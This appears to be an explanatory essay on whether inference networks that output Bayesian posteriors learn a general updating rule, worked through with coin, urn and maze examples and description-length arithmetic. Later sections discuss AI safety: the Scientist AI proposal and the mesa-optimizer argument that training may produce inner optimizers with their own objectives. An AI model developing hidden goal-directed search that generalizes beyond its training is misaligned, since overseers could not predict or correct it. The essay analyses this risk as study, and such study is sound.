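# Is a general inference procedure the shortest map from datasets to posteriors?

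## Posteriors, inference networks and description length

Bayesian inference starts with a set of hypotheses and a probability for each, then uses a dataset to revise those probabilities. The revised probabilities are called the posterior. Researchers now train neural networks to take a dataset and output the posterior, or a prediction that follows from it, in one step. Such a network computes the posterior map, a function from datasets to answers. It could represent this function as a table of answers, a list of hypotheses, or a general procedure that works out each answer. According to an argument from information theory, the general procedure is the shortest of these to write down once there are enough different datasets to answer, so training that favours short solutions should arrive at it.

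### One coin of unknown bias

Take a coin that lands heads with a probability θ that the reasoner does not know. The prior is what the reasoner believes about θ before any toss. The likelihood is the probability of the observed tosses if θ had some particular value. For h heads and n − h tails in a definite order it is θ^h (1 − θ)^(n − h). Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, writes Bayes' rule for data x as

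p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x).

The left side of Bayes' rule is the posterior. The right side is the likelihood times the prior, divided by the evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over every value of θ, weighted by the prior. This division makes the posterior add up to one.

Suppose first that the coin comes from a bag with equal numbers of three kinds, with θ at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and that ten tosses give seven heads. The three likelihoods are in the ratio 27 : 1,024 : 2,187. The priors are equal, so the posterior probabilities are in the same ratio, which makes them about 0.8%, 31.6% and 67.5%. To predict the next toss, the reasoner averages the three biases with these weights and gets 0.667. This is the posterior prediction (called the "posterior predictive" in the literature). It is lower than 0.75, the bias of the most likely coin, because the fair coin still has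 almost a third of the probability.

Now drop the bag and let every θ between 0 and 1 be equally plausible, which is the uniform prior. The averages become integrals, but easy ones. The evidence for h heads in n tosses comes to h!(n − h)!/(n + 1)!. The probability of heads on the next toss is the evidence for the data with one more head, divided by the evidence for the data as they stand, and nearly everything cancels:

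(h + 1) / (n + 2).

Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced this formula, the rule of succession, in the 18th century. It is equivalent to adding one head and one tail to the observed counts, then taking the fraction of heads. It gives 1/2 with no data, 2/3 after a single head, and 8/12, or about 0.667, after seven heads in ten tosses.

That is, by coincidence, almost exactly what the reasoner with the bag predicted. After a hundred heads in a row, the uniform prior gives 101/102, about 0.99, while the reasoner with the bag stays at 0.75, because no coin in the bag lands heads more often than that. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly and differ only in their priors. A network can likewise do Bayesian inference very well with a prior that does not fit the problem it is given.

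The formula uses only the counts h and n, not the order of the tosses. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences but only 11 possible values of h, so the posterior map for ten tosses has 1,024 inputs if each sequence is an input, or 11 if each value of h is. Anyone making a claim about "enough datasets" has to specify which they are counting.

### Networks that output posteriors

The coin example is easy because its integral has a closed form, which most such integrals lack. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of wet grass. It is easy to say how probable wet grass is if it rains, but much harder to say how probable rain is if the grass is wet, because one must add up all the other ways grass gets wet, such as sprinklers, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. In such cases, statisticians approximate the posterior,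 for instance with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which takes a long random walk through the hypotheses and records how often it visits each. They must start such a procedure from scratch for every new dataset, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) points out.

An inference network replaces the repeated runs with one long training run. For the coin, a program draws a bias θ from the prior, tosses a simulated coin with that bias n times, and then tosses it once more. The network receives the n tosses and outputs a probability q that the extra toss is heads. Its penalty, the log loss, is −log q if the extra toss was heads and −log(1 − q) if it was tails. The program adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower this penalty, then repeats the process with a new θ and a new dataset, perhaps millions of times.

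This loop never uses Bayes' rule, and the network never receives θ. Even so, among simulated datasets with seven heads in ten tosses, two thirds continue with heads because the simulator draws θ from the uniform prior, so the average penalty over them is lowest at q = 2/3. The same reasoning applies to every other dataset, so the network with the lowest possible average loss always outputs (h + 1)/(n + 2). *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of such networks, states the general result that minimizing the loss minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the network's prediction and the true posterior prediction. The loss therefore determines what an ideal network outputs, but not how it computes that output.

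The term "inference network" appears in *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide for scientists whose theories take the form of simulators. A network that outputs the posterior can supply samples from it in a single pass, within milliseconds. Some related methods train a network to output the likelihood instead, and sampling then takes seconds or minutes for each new observation. Both approaches are called amortized inference. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the computation used in training comes first and is shared across all later analyses. The resulting posteriors are still approximate, and Delaunoy found in experiments that these methods can produce overconfident ones.

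*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) applied this approach to transformers, under the name prior-data fitted networks. The method works for any prior that can be sampled, and on two standard families of Bayesian models it was orders of magnitude faster than the usual approximations. Networks of this kind train on millions of synthetic datasets, according to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026). The best known is TabPFN, which fills in missing columns of tables. Its developers generate the training datasets from randomly built causal models, and users can then give it a table from a field it wasn't trained on. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applies TabPFN versions 3 and 3.5 to explosives and similar compounds in this way.

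A transformer can learn from a dataset in its input, or context, while its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning, and *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025) describes it as happening without an explicit update of any task-specific parameters. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher and colleagues, 2025) treats amortization as the principle that in-context methods and simulation-based inference share. It also uses architectures that ignore the order of the examples, since the true posterior doesn't depend on it. An ordinary language model lacks this built-in property, so when order is irrelevant it has to learn that from data.

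*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes generalizing across prompts from generalizing across tasks. A network may handle new examples from a familiar kind of task and still fail on a task that never appeared in pretraining. For example, a network that had learned only the three coins in the bag would do well on new sequences of tosses from those coins and badly on a coin with a bias of 0.95.

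The datasets can also be natural text instead of simulator output. Each document in a language model's training data poses a small inference problem, in which the model has to infer what sort of text it is and predict what comes next. Nobody chose the prior, which makes the result harder to check. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested seven open-weight language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on sequences of 100 coin tosses, and compared the probability each gave to heads with (h + 1)/(n + 2), where h is the number of heads in n tosses. The predictions moved in the right direction, and larger models separated coins of bias 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 more clearly. But the updates were the wrong size. Small models often stayed too close to 0.5, and larger ones frequently moved toward 0 or 1 when the formula gave a moderate probability.

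These were Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, which are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The formula is also correct only for a uniform prior, which training on text need not produce. A model that departs from it may therefore be doing Bayesian inference poorly, or doing it reasonably well from a different prior. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) examines whether a model's predictions resemble those of Bayesian inference, and does not claim that the model explicitly performs such inference internally.

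### Description length

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* compares three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. The third looks random but has about four times as many 0s as 1s, so a code can save bits by giving 0 a shorter codeword than 1. The ideal length for a symbol of probability p is −log₂ p bits, which is 0.32 bits for a 0 and 2.32 bits for a 1, or about 7,220 bits for the whole string. (Codes reach such fractional lengths by encoding many symbols together.) The log loss of an inference network is the same quantity, the number of bits needed to transmit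 the extra toss using the network's prediction.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it in a general-purpose programming language. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) defines the complexity of a function as the length of the shortest program that computes it. This definition applies here because a posterior map is a function. For the coin, a tiny program computes the map by counting the heads, adding one, and dividing by the number of tosses plus two.

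No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Vitányi (2020) proves this in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, roughly as follows. Suppose some program could compute it. Then a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least a billion bits. This longer program consists of some fixed text plus the number one billion, which takes 30 bits to write. It is therefore far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the fact that any program printing that string must be at least a billion bits long.

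Any program that prints a string gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest program that does. A file compressor also gives one, if the length of the decompressor is added to that of the compressed file. Another method is to run all programs up to a certain length for longer and longer, keeping the shortest that has printed the string so far. This estimate never rises and eventually reaches the true value, but no general test can tell when it has, and it can stay far too high for a long time. An ordinary compressor detects no pattern in the digits of π, although a short program generates them. An explicit short code therefore shows that a posterior map is simple, but failing to find one shows very little, and a code described as *the shortest* is usually only the shortest found so far.

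The choice of language also matters, but the invariance theorem limits how much. The shortest programs for the same data in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. This constant can be thought of as the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. It is negligible with enough data but can determine the result when there is little, and Grünwald gives this as one of two reasons why the idealized theory has no direct practical use, the other being uncomputability. Vitányi similarly criticizes published estimates of complexities below about 20 bits, because they rest on a theorem with a hidden constant much larger than 100 bits. The coin formula is short enough to fall in this range, so its exact length in bits depends mostly on the language. It is more reliable to compare how code length grows with the number of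 datasets.

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 on, turns all this into a method for choosing hypotheses. In its simplest form, the two-part code, one picks the hypothesis H that minimizes

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) the number that describe the data with its help. Take the third string again, and say that it has exactly 2,000 ones. The hypothesis of a fair coin costs next to nothing to state but leaves 10,000 bits of data. A "hypothesis" that simply lists the string leaves nothing to encode, but costs 10,000 bits itself. The hypothesis of a coin with bias 0.2 must state the number of ones, which takes about 13 bits, and leaves 7,219, for a total of roughly 7,233.

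A slightly shorter code is possible. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that two-part codes are generally suboptimal. They describe a prequential code, which states no hypothesis and encodes each symbol using a probability predicted from the preceding symbols. With the rule of succession as the predictor, this code encodes the same string in about 7,226 bits.

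For neural networks, Shaw and colleagues present the two-part code as a message from Alice to Bob, who both already have the inputs. Alice first sends the weights, using a number of bits that depends on a prior over weights that the two agreed on beforehand. She then sends the labels, which take as many bits as the ordinary training loss measured in bits. The choice of prior can greatly change the length of the message. At a flat 16 bits per weight, a network with a billion weights takes 16 billion bits to send, even if all it computes is (h + 1)/(n + 2). A better code for the weights might reduce that to about the length of the formula.

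Let H be a posterior map, and let D be the extra tosses that the network has to predict. Two codes for the same map make the same predictions, so they have the same L(D | H) and can differ only in L(H). The comparison is therefore between the number of bits needed to write the map as a table of answers, as a list of hypotheses, and as a rule for updating. Whether gradient descent, the usual training method, favours a small L(H) is a separate, empirical question.

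### The Scientist AI proposal

The question matters partly because of AI safety. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. A world model generates theories, with a prior that falls exponentially as a theory's description gets longer, and an "inference machine", which is a very large inference network, approximates the posterior prediction over those theories. The worry is that the objective specifies the answers but not the method, so training may produce an internal general-purpose algorithm that nobody specified. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) consider a more specific worry, that an "inner optimizer", a search process with its own objective, might emerge inside the network and generalize in goal-directed ways that training never rewarded.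 They do not rule this out, but argue that serious harm would require a coordinated pattern of wrong predictions over many queries, that networks with such a pattern are rare at any given level of loss, and that training on a fixed dataset, with no reward for the consequences of a prediction, does not directly favor them. From these premises they prove a bound on the probability of a dangerous network, but the premises themselves rest on plausibility arguments. The description-length argument, if it works, supports only the emergence of a general inference procedure, which falls well short of an optimizer with goals because Bayes' rule contains no preference among outcomes.

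## Counting the bits: an answer table, a hypothesis list and an updating rule

Here is the description-length argument, one step at a time.

1. An inference network has to give the right answer in M different cases, and M is large.
2. An answer table, which stores a separate answer of b bits for each case, takes about M × b bits.
3. All the answers follow from one prior and one likelihood, and both of these are short.
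4. A program that contains the prior, the likelihood and a procedure for applying Bayes' rule therefore gives the same answers, at a length that hardly grows with M.
5. Training favours networks that implement short codes.
6. So once M is large enough, training favours a network that works its answers out.

Arithmetic can't establish step 5, because it is a claim about gradient descent. The first four steps involve counting, and the result depends heavily on what we treat as a case.

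If each observation has k possible values and a dataset is an ordered list of n observations, there are k^n possible datasets. The answer table therefore takes about b × k^n bits, and each additional observation multiplies the table's length by k.

The number of bits needed for a hypothesis list is the number of hypotheses times the length of each, plus the length of a fixed program that applies Bayes' rule to the list. This total does not depend on the number of datasets. A list also gives an answer for every dataset, including those that never came up in training. Showing that an answer table is too long therefore gives no reason to expect anything more general than a list.

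An updating rule takes at most

L(prior) + L(likelihood) + c

bits, where c is the length of the inference procedure. Two results that Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, proves in a few lines justify this bound. If a program computes one object from another, then the output has a description at most a constant longer than that of the input. And a pair of objects costs the sum of the two descriptions plus a little extra, because the reader has to know where the first one ends. One way to mark the end is to write the length of the first part in binary with every digit doubled, then 01 as a full stop, then the two parts themselves. For a prior of 1,000 bits the extra cost is 22 bits, so it is safe to ignore.

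### Up to 20 coin tosses

For a coin of unknown bias with a uniform prior, an answer table could list the probability that the next toss is heads after every sequence of 0 to 20 tosses. The table would cover 2^21 − 1 = 2,097,151 sequences and, at 16 bits an answer, take 33,554,416 bits, or about four megabytes. The rule of succession gives the same probability as (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. It fits in a 30-character Python function, `lambda s:(sum(s)+1)/(len(s)+2)`, which takes 240 bits at 8 bits a character, so the table is about 140,000 times as long.

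Most of that factor disappears without any Bayesian calculation. The order of the tosses doesn't affect the answer, so the table needs only one row for each pair of counts, which makes 231 rows and 3,696 bits. Swapping heads and tails turns an answer p into 1 − p, which cuts the table to 121 rows and 1,936 bits. That is still eight times as long as the Python function, excluding the code the table needs to count heads and find the row. But Python has `sum`, `len` and division built in, and a program in a more primitive language would have to include them. The constant that separates two languages can be arbitrarily large, according to *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012), so at this size nobody can show that the formula is much shorter than a table of counts regardless of language.

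In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) draw the reduction to counts as a grid of states, in which the sequences HT and TH lead to the same state. They also trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on 100,000 simulated sequences of ten tosses. Its memory states, projected onto two dimensions, formed nearly the same grid, so it had learned to ignore order. But the experiment can't show whether the network then computed the formula or stored a value for each of the 66 states, because ten tosses have only 1,024 possible sequences, and under a uniform prior even the rarest would appear about 36 times in the training set. Ortega and colleagues add that nothing in the training objective forces a network to use as few states as possible, and in practice networks often use more.

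A finite hypothesis list can produce the same answers, even though the uniform prior covers infinitely many biases. Gauss's method of numerical integration computes the integral of any polynomial of degree 21 or less exactly, as a weighted sum over 11 points. The rule of succession for up to 20 tosses uses only integrals of such polynomials. So with 11 suitably chosen biases and unequal prior probabilities, Bayes' rule gives (h + 1)/(n + 2) on all 2,097,151 sequences. Storing the 11 biases and 11 prior probabilities at 16 bits each takes 352 bits, with a small rounding error in the answers, and the program that applies Bayes' rule to them takes perhaps another hundred characters.

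The codes separate when the range of datasets grows. These are their lengths in bits, leaving out the fixed programs that look up a row or apply Bayes' rule:

| Code | Up to 20 tosses | Up to 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer table, one row per sequence | 33,554,416 | 4 × 10^31 |
| Answer table, one row per pair of counts | 3,696 | 82,416 |
| Hypothesis list | 352 | 1,632 |
| Formula | 240 | 240 |

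The table of sequences grows exponentially with the number of tosses, and the table of counts grows with the square of that number. The list grows in proportion to the number of tosses, because the bag needs about half as many coins as there are tosses. The formula stays the same size. The codes also behave differently outside their range, which no test on sequences of up to 20 tosses would reveal. After 1,000 heads in a row, the formula gives 0.999, while the bag of 11 coins can't go above 0.989, the bias of its most lopsided coin.

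### 128 draws of eight kinds of ball

Symmetry makes the coin table small mainly because a coin has only two sides. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used a larger version of the problem in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. A transformer sees a sequence of balls drawn from an urn with replacement and has to predict the type of the next ball. Their main setting has eight types and sequences of 128 draws. For each training run, they fixed a set of between 4 and 4,096 urns and chose each urn's eight probabilities at random from a uniform distribution.

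There are 8^128 = 2^384 ordered datasets of full length, or about 4 × 10^115. An answer consists of eight probabilities, of which the last follows from the other seven, so it takes 112 bits at the same precision as before. A table with an answer for every ordered dataset could not exist. If order is ignored, there are only 138,432,467,745 cases, or about 1.4 × 10^11, which is the number of ways to divide 128 draws among eight types. The table would still fill about 1.9 terabytes.

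If the prior is uniform over all possible urns, there is one more reduction. The probability that the next ball is of type i is then

(n_i + 1) / (n + 8),

where n_i is the number of balls of that type among the n drawn so far. (Wurgaft and colleagues print the sequence length alone as the denominator, but the eight probabilities only add up to one with the 8 included.) The answer depends on two numbers instead of eight, and a table for every n up to 128 needs only 8,385 rows, or 17 kilobytes. A Python function for the same formula has 36 characters.

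This last shortcut depends on the prior. If the balls come from one of 4,096 particular urns, the number of blue balls helps to identify the urn, so it matters for predicting red ones. The table then can't shrink below the 1.4 × 10^11 rows in any such simple way. The hypothesis list is the natural code here. For each urn, it multiplies the probabilities of all the balls drawn so far, then averages the urns' predictions using these products as weights. Storing the urns takes 4,096 × 112 = 458,752 bits, about 57 kilobytes, so the list is some 34 million times shorter than the table of counts.

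The list and the formula are both far shorter than the table, but they encode different posterior maps. The list is what Wurgaft and colleagues call the memorizing predictor, whose prior covers only the urns in the training set. The formula is their generalizing predictor, whose prior is the distribution that the urns came from. The list predicts sequences from the training urns better than the formula does, so in the two-part code it has a shorter L(D | H), but its L(H) is longer. Which total is smaller depends on the number of urns and the amount of data.

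The figure of 2^384 also exaggerates the table's difficulties, because most of these datasets never come up in training. A run in this setting lasted 100,000 steps with 64 sequences each, so the network saw 6.4 million sequences. It makes a prediction at each of the 128 positions, which gives at most 819 million cases. A table of just these answers takes about 11 gigabytes, plus the space needed to record which dataset each row belongs to. (A full table doesn't need this extra space, because the position of a row identifies its dataset.) That's enormous next to 36 characters, but a computer can hold it, and the gap would narrow further for a smaller training set. The relevant M in step 2 is the number of distinct cases that come up in training. The main problem with the partial table is that it has no answer for a new dataset. Each batch consists of freshly generated sequences, so the table's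 old rows would almost never apply again, except to the first few draws of a sequence.

### Most maps have no short code

The formula succeeds in these examples, but almost no table, however large, has a much shorter equivalent. The answers in a table, read from top to bottom, form one of 2^(Mb) possible strings of M × b binary digits. Fewer than 2^(Mb − r) programs are shorter than Mb − r bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one table in 2^r can be printed by a program that saves more than r bits. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* states the same bound for strings in general. The bound holds in every programming language, since no language has more programs of a given length than there are bit strings of that length.

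So fewer than one in a million of all possible tables the size of the 231-row coin table can be shortened by more than 20 of their 3,696 bits. Writing the table that the uniform prior produces as a Python program saves more than 3,000 bits.

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, apply this kind of counting to neural networks. There are 2^(2^n) ways to assign a yes or no to every string of n bits, so a network that computes a typical one of these functions takes at least 2^n bits to describe. For n above 260, that is more bits than there are atoms in the universe. A function that gives the probability that a million-pixel greyscale image shows a cat would be a list of 256^1,000,000 numbers if it had no structure. Yet networks with a few million parameters recognize cats. Lin and colleagues conclude that the functions people want networks to learn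 are a tiny and very atypical subset of all possible functions.

Part of their explanation is Bayes' rule. The probability of "cat" given the pixels is a complicated function, but it follows from the probability of the pixels given "cat", which they hope is simpler because a physical process produced the picture. They measure simplicity using −ln p, which turns products of probabilities into sums. Written this way, an arbitrary probability distribution over n-bit strings needs up to 2^n coefficients. Coin tosses need only two, because every head contributes −ln θ and every tail −ln(1 − θ). Symmetry, locality (each part depends directly on only a few others) and interactions among only a few variables at a time shorten many physical descriptions in a similar way.

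How far this carries over to real networks is open to dispute. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects that the functions networks implement may not be the simple ones familiar to physicists. Recognizing a dog from its pixels, for example, might depend on a great many statistical regularities with no short summary. The coin and urn examples avoid this problem because somebody wrote their priors in a line of code.

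Bayes' rule does not by itself make a map short. For any table of next-toss probabilities, even one filled with random digits, a Bayesian reasoner who is certain of the single hypothesis that the tosses follow exactly those probabilities will agree with every row. The prior then takes almost no space, but the likelihood is the table itself and still takes M × b bits. The 4,096 urns are a milder case. Because their probabilities are random, nearly every such set of urns needs most of the 458,752 bits. A careful code saves about a fifth, since each urn's probabilities must add up to one and the order of the urns is irrelevant, but the counting bound rules out saving much more. Step 3 of the argument is therefore a substantive assumption about where the data come from, and every later step depends on it.

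### The rule's length is an upper bound

When the prior and likelihood are short, the posterior map has a code no longer than their combined length, but a shorter one may exist. For the coin, a straightforward updating rule would state the uniform prior and the likelihood θ^h (1 − θ)^(n − h), then call a routine for numerical integration. This program would work, so its length is an upper bound. But doing the algebra by hand gives (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is much shorter and contains no prior, likelihood or integral.

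This example weakens the conclusion in step 6. The shortest known code for the coin's posterior map is a specialised formula that is useless for any other problem. If the prior changes, we can adapt the longer program with one new line, but we have to derive a new formula. A general inference procedure can save bits only if it replaces several such formulas, and the number it must replace is another break-even point. Working out an answer takes fewer bits than storing all of them, but this doesn't establish that a general procedure is shorter than the formulas it would replace.

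*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that no one can certify in general that a given code is the shortest. Gregory Chaitin proved that for any formal theory whose theorems are all true, there is a number of bits above which the theory can't prove a lower bound on the complexity of any particular string. Shen gives 100,000 as a rough upper limit on this number for the usual theories of mathematics. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity far above 100,000 bits, but those theories can't prove that it does. The counting bound doesn't help, because it applies to most maps without identifying any of them.

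### The same argument about search

An earlier form of the description-length argument is well known in AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce a mesa-optimizer, their term for an inner optimizer that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. One reason they expect this to happen is compression. Some tasks require very complex behaviour, and training methods tend to favour less complex networks. A network that searches for good actions needs to contain only the search procedure and the objective, not the actions themselves. They expect the effect to be strongest where the details vary widely but one strategy works throughout, as in chess or Go. They add that a classifier trained on random noise would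 probably gain nothing from compression, which the counting bound also implies.

In their illustration, a network receives a maze and must output a path through it, and training uses only one maze. The network could store the path. But if the maze is long enough, a program that solves any maze is shorter than the list of turns for this one, so a strong enough preference for short programs would produce a general maze solver from a single training example.

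Suppose that a path-finding program takes 2,000 bits and that every junction in a maze offers two ways to go. Storing a path through 500 junctions takes 500 bits, which is less than the program, but storing a path through 5,000 junctions takes 5,000 bits, which is more. The program doesn't have to contain the maze, which arrives as input, just as a dataset does for an inference network. In terms of the answer table, the longer path has M = 1 and b = 5,000. A program can therefore be shorter than the table even when there is only one case, if the answer is very long. The posterior for one dataset over a million hypotheses would be such an answer.

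When there are few cases and the answers are short, an answer table is shorter than a search program, even where search looks indispensable. A reader commenting on the version of this argument that Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues posted on the Alignment Forum proposed a game to show that rules of thumb can't always replace search. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and after each turn the cryptographic function SHA-256 scrambles the string. After ten turns, the first bit of the result decides who wins. The only obvious way to choose a move is to try out the continuations. But because the game starts from the empty string, players can face only 1,023 positions, and a table with the best move for each takes 1,023 bits. A search program would have to include SHA-256, whose 64 standard constants alone take up 2,048 bits if written out directly. If the game starts from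 a random string instead, as the reader also suggested, there are far too many starting positions for a table to be practical.

Hubinger himself described the trade-off in terms of tables in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He said a lookup table that behaves like an optimizer is very large but fast, while the optimizer is small and slow. Description length counts only size, and according to the forum post *inner search processes are not compute efficient*, the argument's main flaw is that it ignores running time. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked in which description languages optimizers are supposed to be simple, and mentioned the size of a network's weights and its number of layers as two candidates. Hubinger said he didn't know. He thought search had fairly low Kolmogorov complexity and guessed that it was not hard to write in network weights, but he had no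 strong results to support this.

The 2019 paper also contains a small mathematical model, which resembles the compression argument without being a version of it. Its unit is optimization power, the number of times a selection process cuts the set of remaining candidates in half. Choosing one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Training supplies P bits in total, and there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. The network can also do x bits of optimization by itself when it runs, but training has to spend f(x) bits to give it that ability. What remains is spread over the N situations, so that each gets

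(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits of optimization, and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this largest.

Hubinger and colleagues do not specify f. If, for example, f(x) = x² and P = 10,000, the expression is largest at x = N/2, unless f(N/2) exceeds P, in which case x is limited to 100.

| Situations N | Best x | Bits from training, per situation | Total per situation | Total if x = 0 |
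|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With ten situations, the network's own optimization adds a quarter of a percent. With a thousand, it accounts for the entire total, which is ten times what training could have achieved by tuning each situation separately. The shift is gradual because of the choice of f. With f(x) = 50x, the best x would instead jump from zero to 200 as N passes 50.

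A third choice is to assume that an optimizer has a fixed overhead F and then delivers X bits in each of N situations. It is worth having when N × X is greater than F. The same kind of inequality applies to code length, since an updating rule is shorter than an answer table when the table's length, M × b, is greater than the length of the rule.

The model rests on strong assumptions, some of which the paper states in footnotes. The number N is vague, since an environment can be divided into situations at many levels of detail. The formula also assumes that nothing learned about one situation helps with another, except through the optimizer, which makes the alternative to search as weak as an answer table with unrelated rows. And it treats f as independent of N, on the grounds that optimization is a general procedure that looks much the same everywhere. A commenter on the forum called this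 last assumption blatantly false, because search that works well in practice relies on knowledge of the domain, which training has to put into the network. For example, finding the longest path in a network of one-way links is easy if the links never form a loop but very hard in general, so a good algorithm depends on which problems it will be used for. One of the paper's authors conceded that f was not fully independent of the environment, but expected most of the variation to lie in how much optimization a task requires. The commenter had the opposite intuition, and neither offered evidence. The same question comes up for inference networks, where this knowledge takes the form of the prior. If a more varied set of datasets calls for a longer prior, the updating rule gets longer as M grows.

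Even if all the assumptions hold, optimization power (how hard a solution is to find) and code length (how many bits it takes to write down) can rank the same two solutions in opposite orders. The rule of succession takes only 30 characters, but a blind search through all 30-character strings would have to go through an enormous number of candidates to find it. An answer table is very long, but a learner can fill it in one row at a time, and each correct row lowers the loss immediately.

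## How large and how compositional the hypothesis space must be

Take two codes for the same posterior map. They give the same answer to every dataset, so only their lengths differ. One is a hypothesis list with D hypotheses at b bits each. The other replaces the list with a description of r bits that generates the same D hypotheses. Both also need the program that applies Bayes' rule, which therefore cancels, and the generating description is shorter when

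D × b > r, that is, when D > r/b.

Describing an urn with eight kinds of ball takes 112 bits at 16 bits per probability, because the eighth probability follows from the other seven. If the generating description takes 4,000 bits, or 500 characters of Python, then r/b is 35.7, and a list of 36 or more urns is longer than the generating description.

For example, suppose the hypotheses are all the urns that hold a fixed number of balls in up to eight colours. There are 8 such urns with one ball, and listing them takes 896 bits. With two balls there are 36 urns, which take 4,032 bits, so the list is slightly longer than a 4,000-bit program. With ten balls there are 19,448 urns and the list takes 2.2 million bits, while only one number in the program changes.

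A hypothesis space with only a few dozen hypotheses can be large enough if some short description generates them, but that condition is much harder to meet than the size requirement.

### A million facts and a million expressions

Imagine a directory that gives each of a million people a random 20-bit number. By the counting bound, almost no such directory has a description much shorter than 20 million bits. Adding more people doesn't help, because the list and its shortest description grow at the same rate, so there is no break-even point. (The figure depends on who has which number. A bare set of a million different 20-bit numbers takes only about 284,000 bits, since just 1,048,576 such numbers exist and it is cheaper to say which ones are missing.)

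Applying six operations in a row to a list of numbers, each chosen from ten such as "reverse", "sort" and "drop the first item", gives a million possible expressions. Specifying one takes log₂ 10^6 = 19.9 bits, about the same as a directory entry. But a short grammar generates them all by choosing one of the ten operations six times. If each definition takes 85 bits and the rest of the grammar 150, the total is 1,000 bits, and a list of the expressions is about 20,000 times as long. This understates the gap, because the 20-bit entries can't be interpreted without the ten definitions. If both codes include the definitions, the grammar needs only 150 more bits, and it becomes shorter than the list at about 8 expressions instead of about 50.

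Different expressions can represent the same hypothesis, though. For example, reversing a list twice leaves it unchanged. If the order of the operations never mattered, the million expressions would compute at most 5,005 different functions. The grammar would still be far shorter than a list of those functions, but counting expressions would overstate the number of hypotheses by a factor of 200.

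A set of hypotheses can have a short description that nobody could find by looking at the set. Computers usually produce "random" numbers from a short program and a starting number, the seed. If 4,096 urns came from such a generator, the program and seed would reproduce them exactly, probably in far fewer than the 458,752 bits of the list. But a nearly correct seed gives completely different urns, so a method that improves its guesses step by step gains nothing from a close guess. *Empirical Lossless Compression Bound of a Data Sequence* (2023) uses pseudo-random sequences to test formulas for the best possible compression, and rejects one that implies they can be compressed. That is a sensible test for codes based on statistical models, even though short programs can generate the sequences. For trained networks, the relevant r is likewise the length of a description that training could reach,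 which may be much longer than the shortest one.

### Measures of compositionality

Several researchers have used description length to define compositionality itself. An early proposal, *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, looked for the most compact grammar of a language and compared encodings by counting their symbols. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, give a more general definition. It applies to representations, the vectors of activity that a network or a brain produces in response to different inputs. A string of symbols, which they call a sentence, names the parts of each vector, and a function f turns the sentence into the vector. The compositionality of a set of vectors Z with sentences W is

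C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W),

where K(Z) is the length of the shortest program that prints the vectors, and K(Z | W) is the length of the shortest program that prints them when it receives the sentences as input. The ratio is high when the vectors carry a lot of information and f is simple. Nobody has to choose the sentences in advance, since they are part of the shortest program for Z.

The definition also applies to hypothesis spaces. The function f maps each sentence to the hypothesis it names, and a distribution over sentences serves as the prior. The r bits of the generating description are then the length of f plus the length of that distribution. An inference network doesn't have to store the sentences, because it computes from each dataset which ones are plausible.

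How compositional must the space be? In one of their constructions, a table assigns a block of numbers to every chunk of n words, and f joins the blocks together. Take a vocabulary of ten words, sentences of six words, and vectors of 96 bits. The table then has these sizes:

| Words per chunk | Rows in the table | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 160 |
| 2 | 100 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 48,000 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 96,000,000 |

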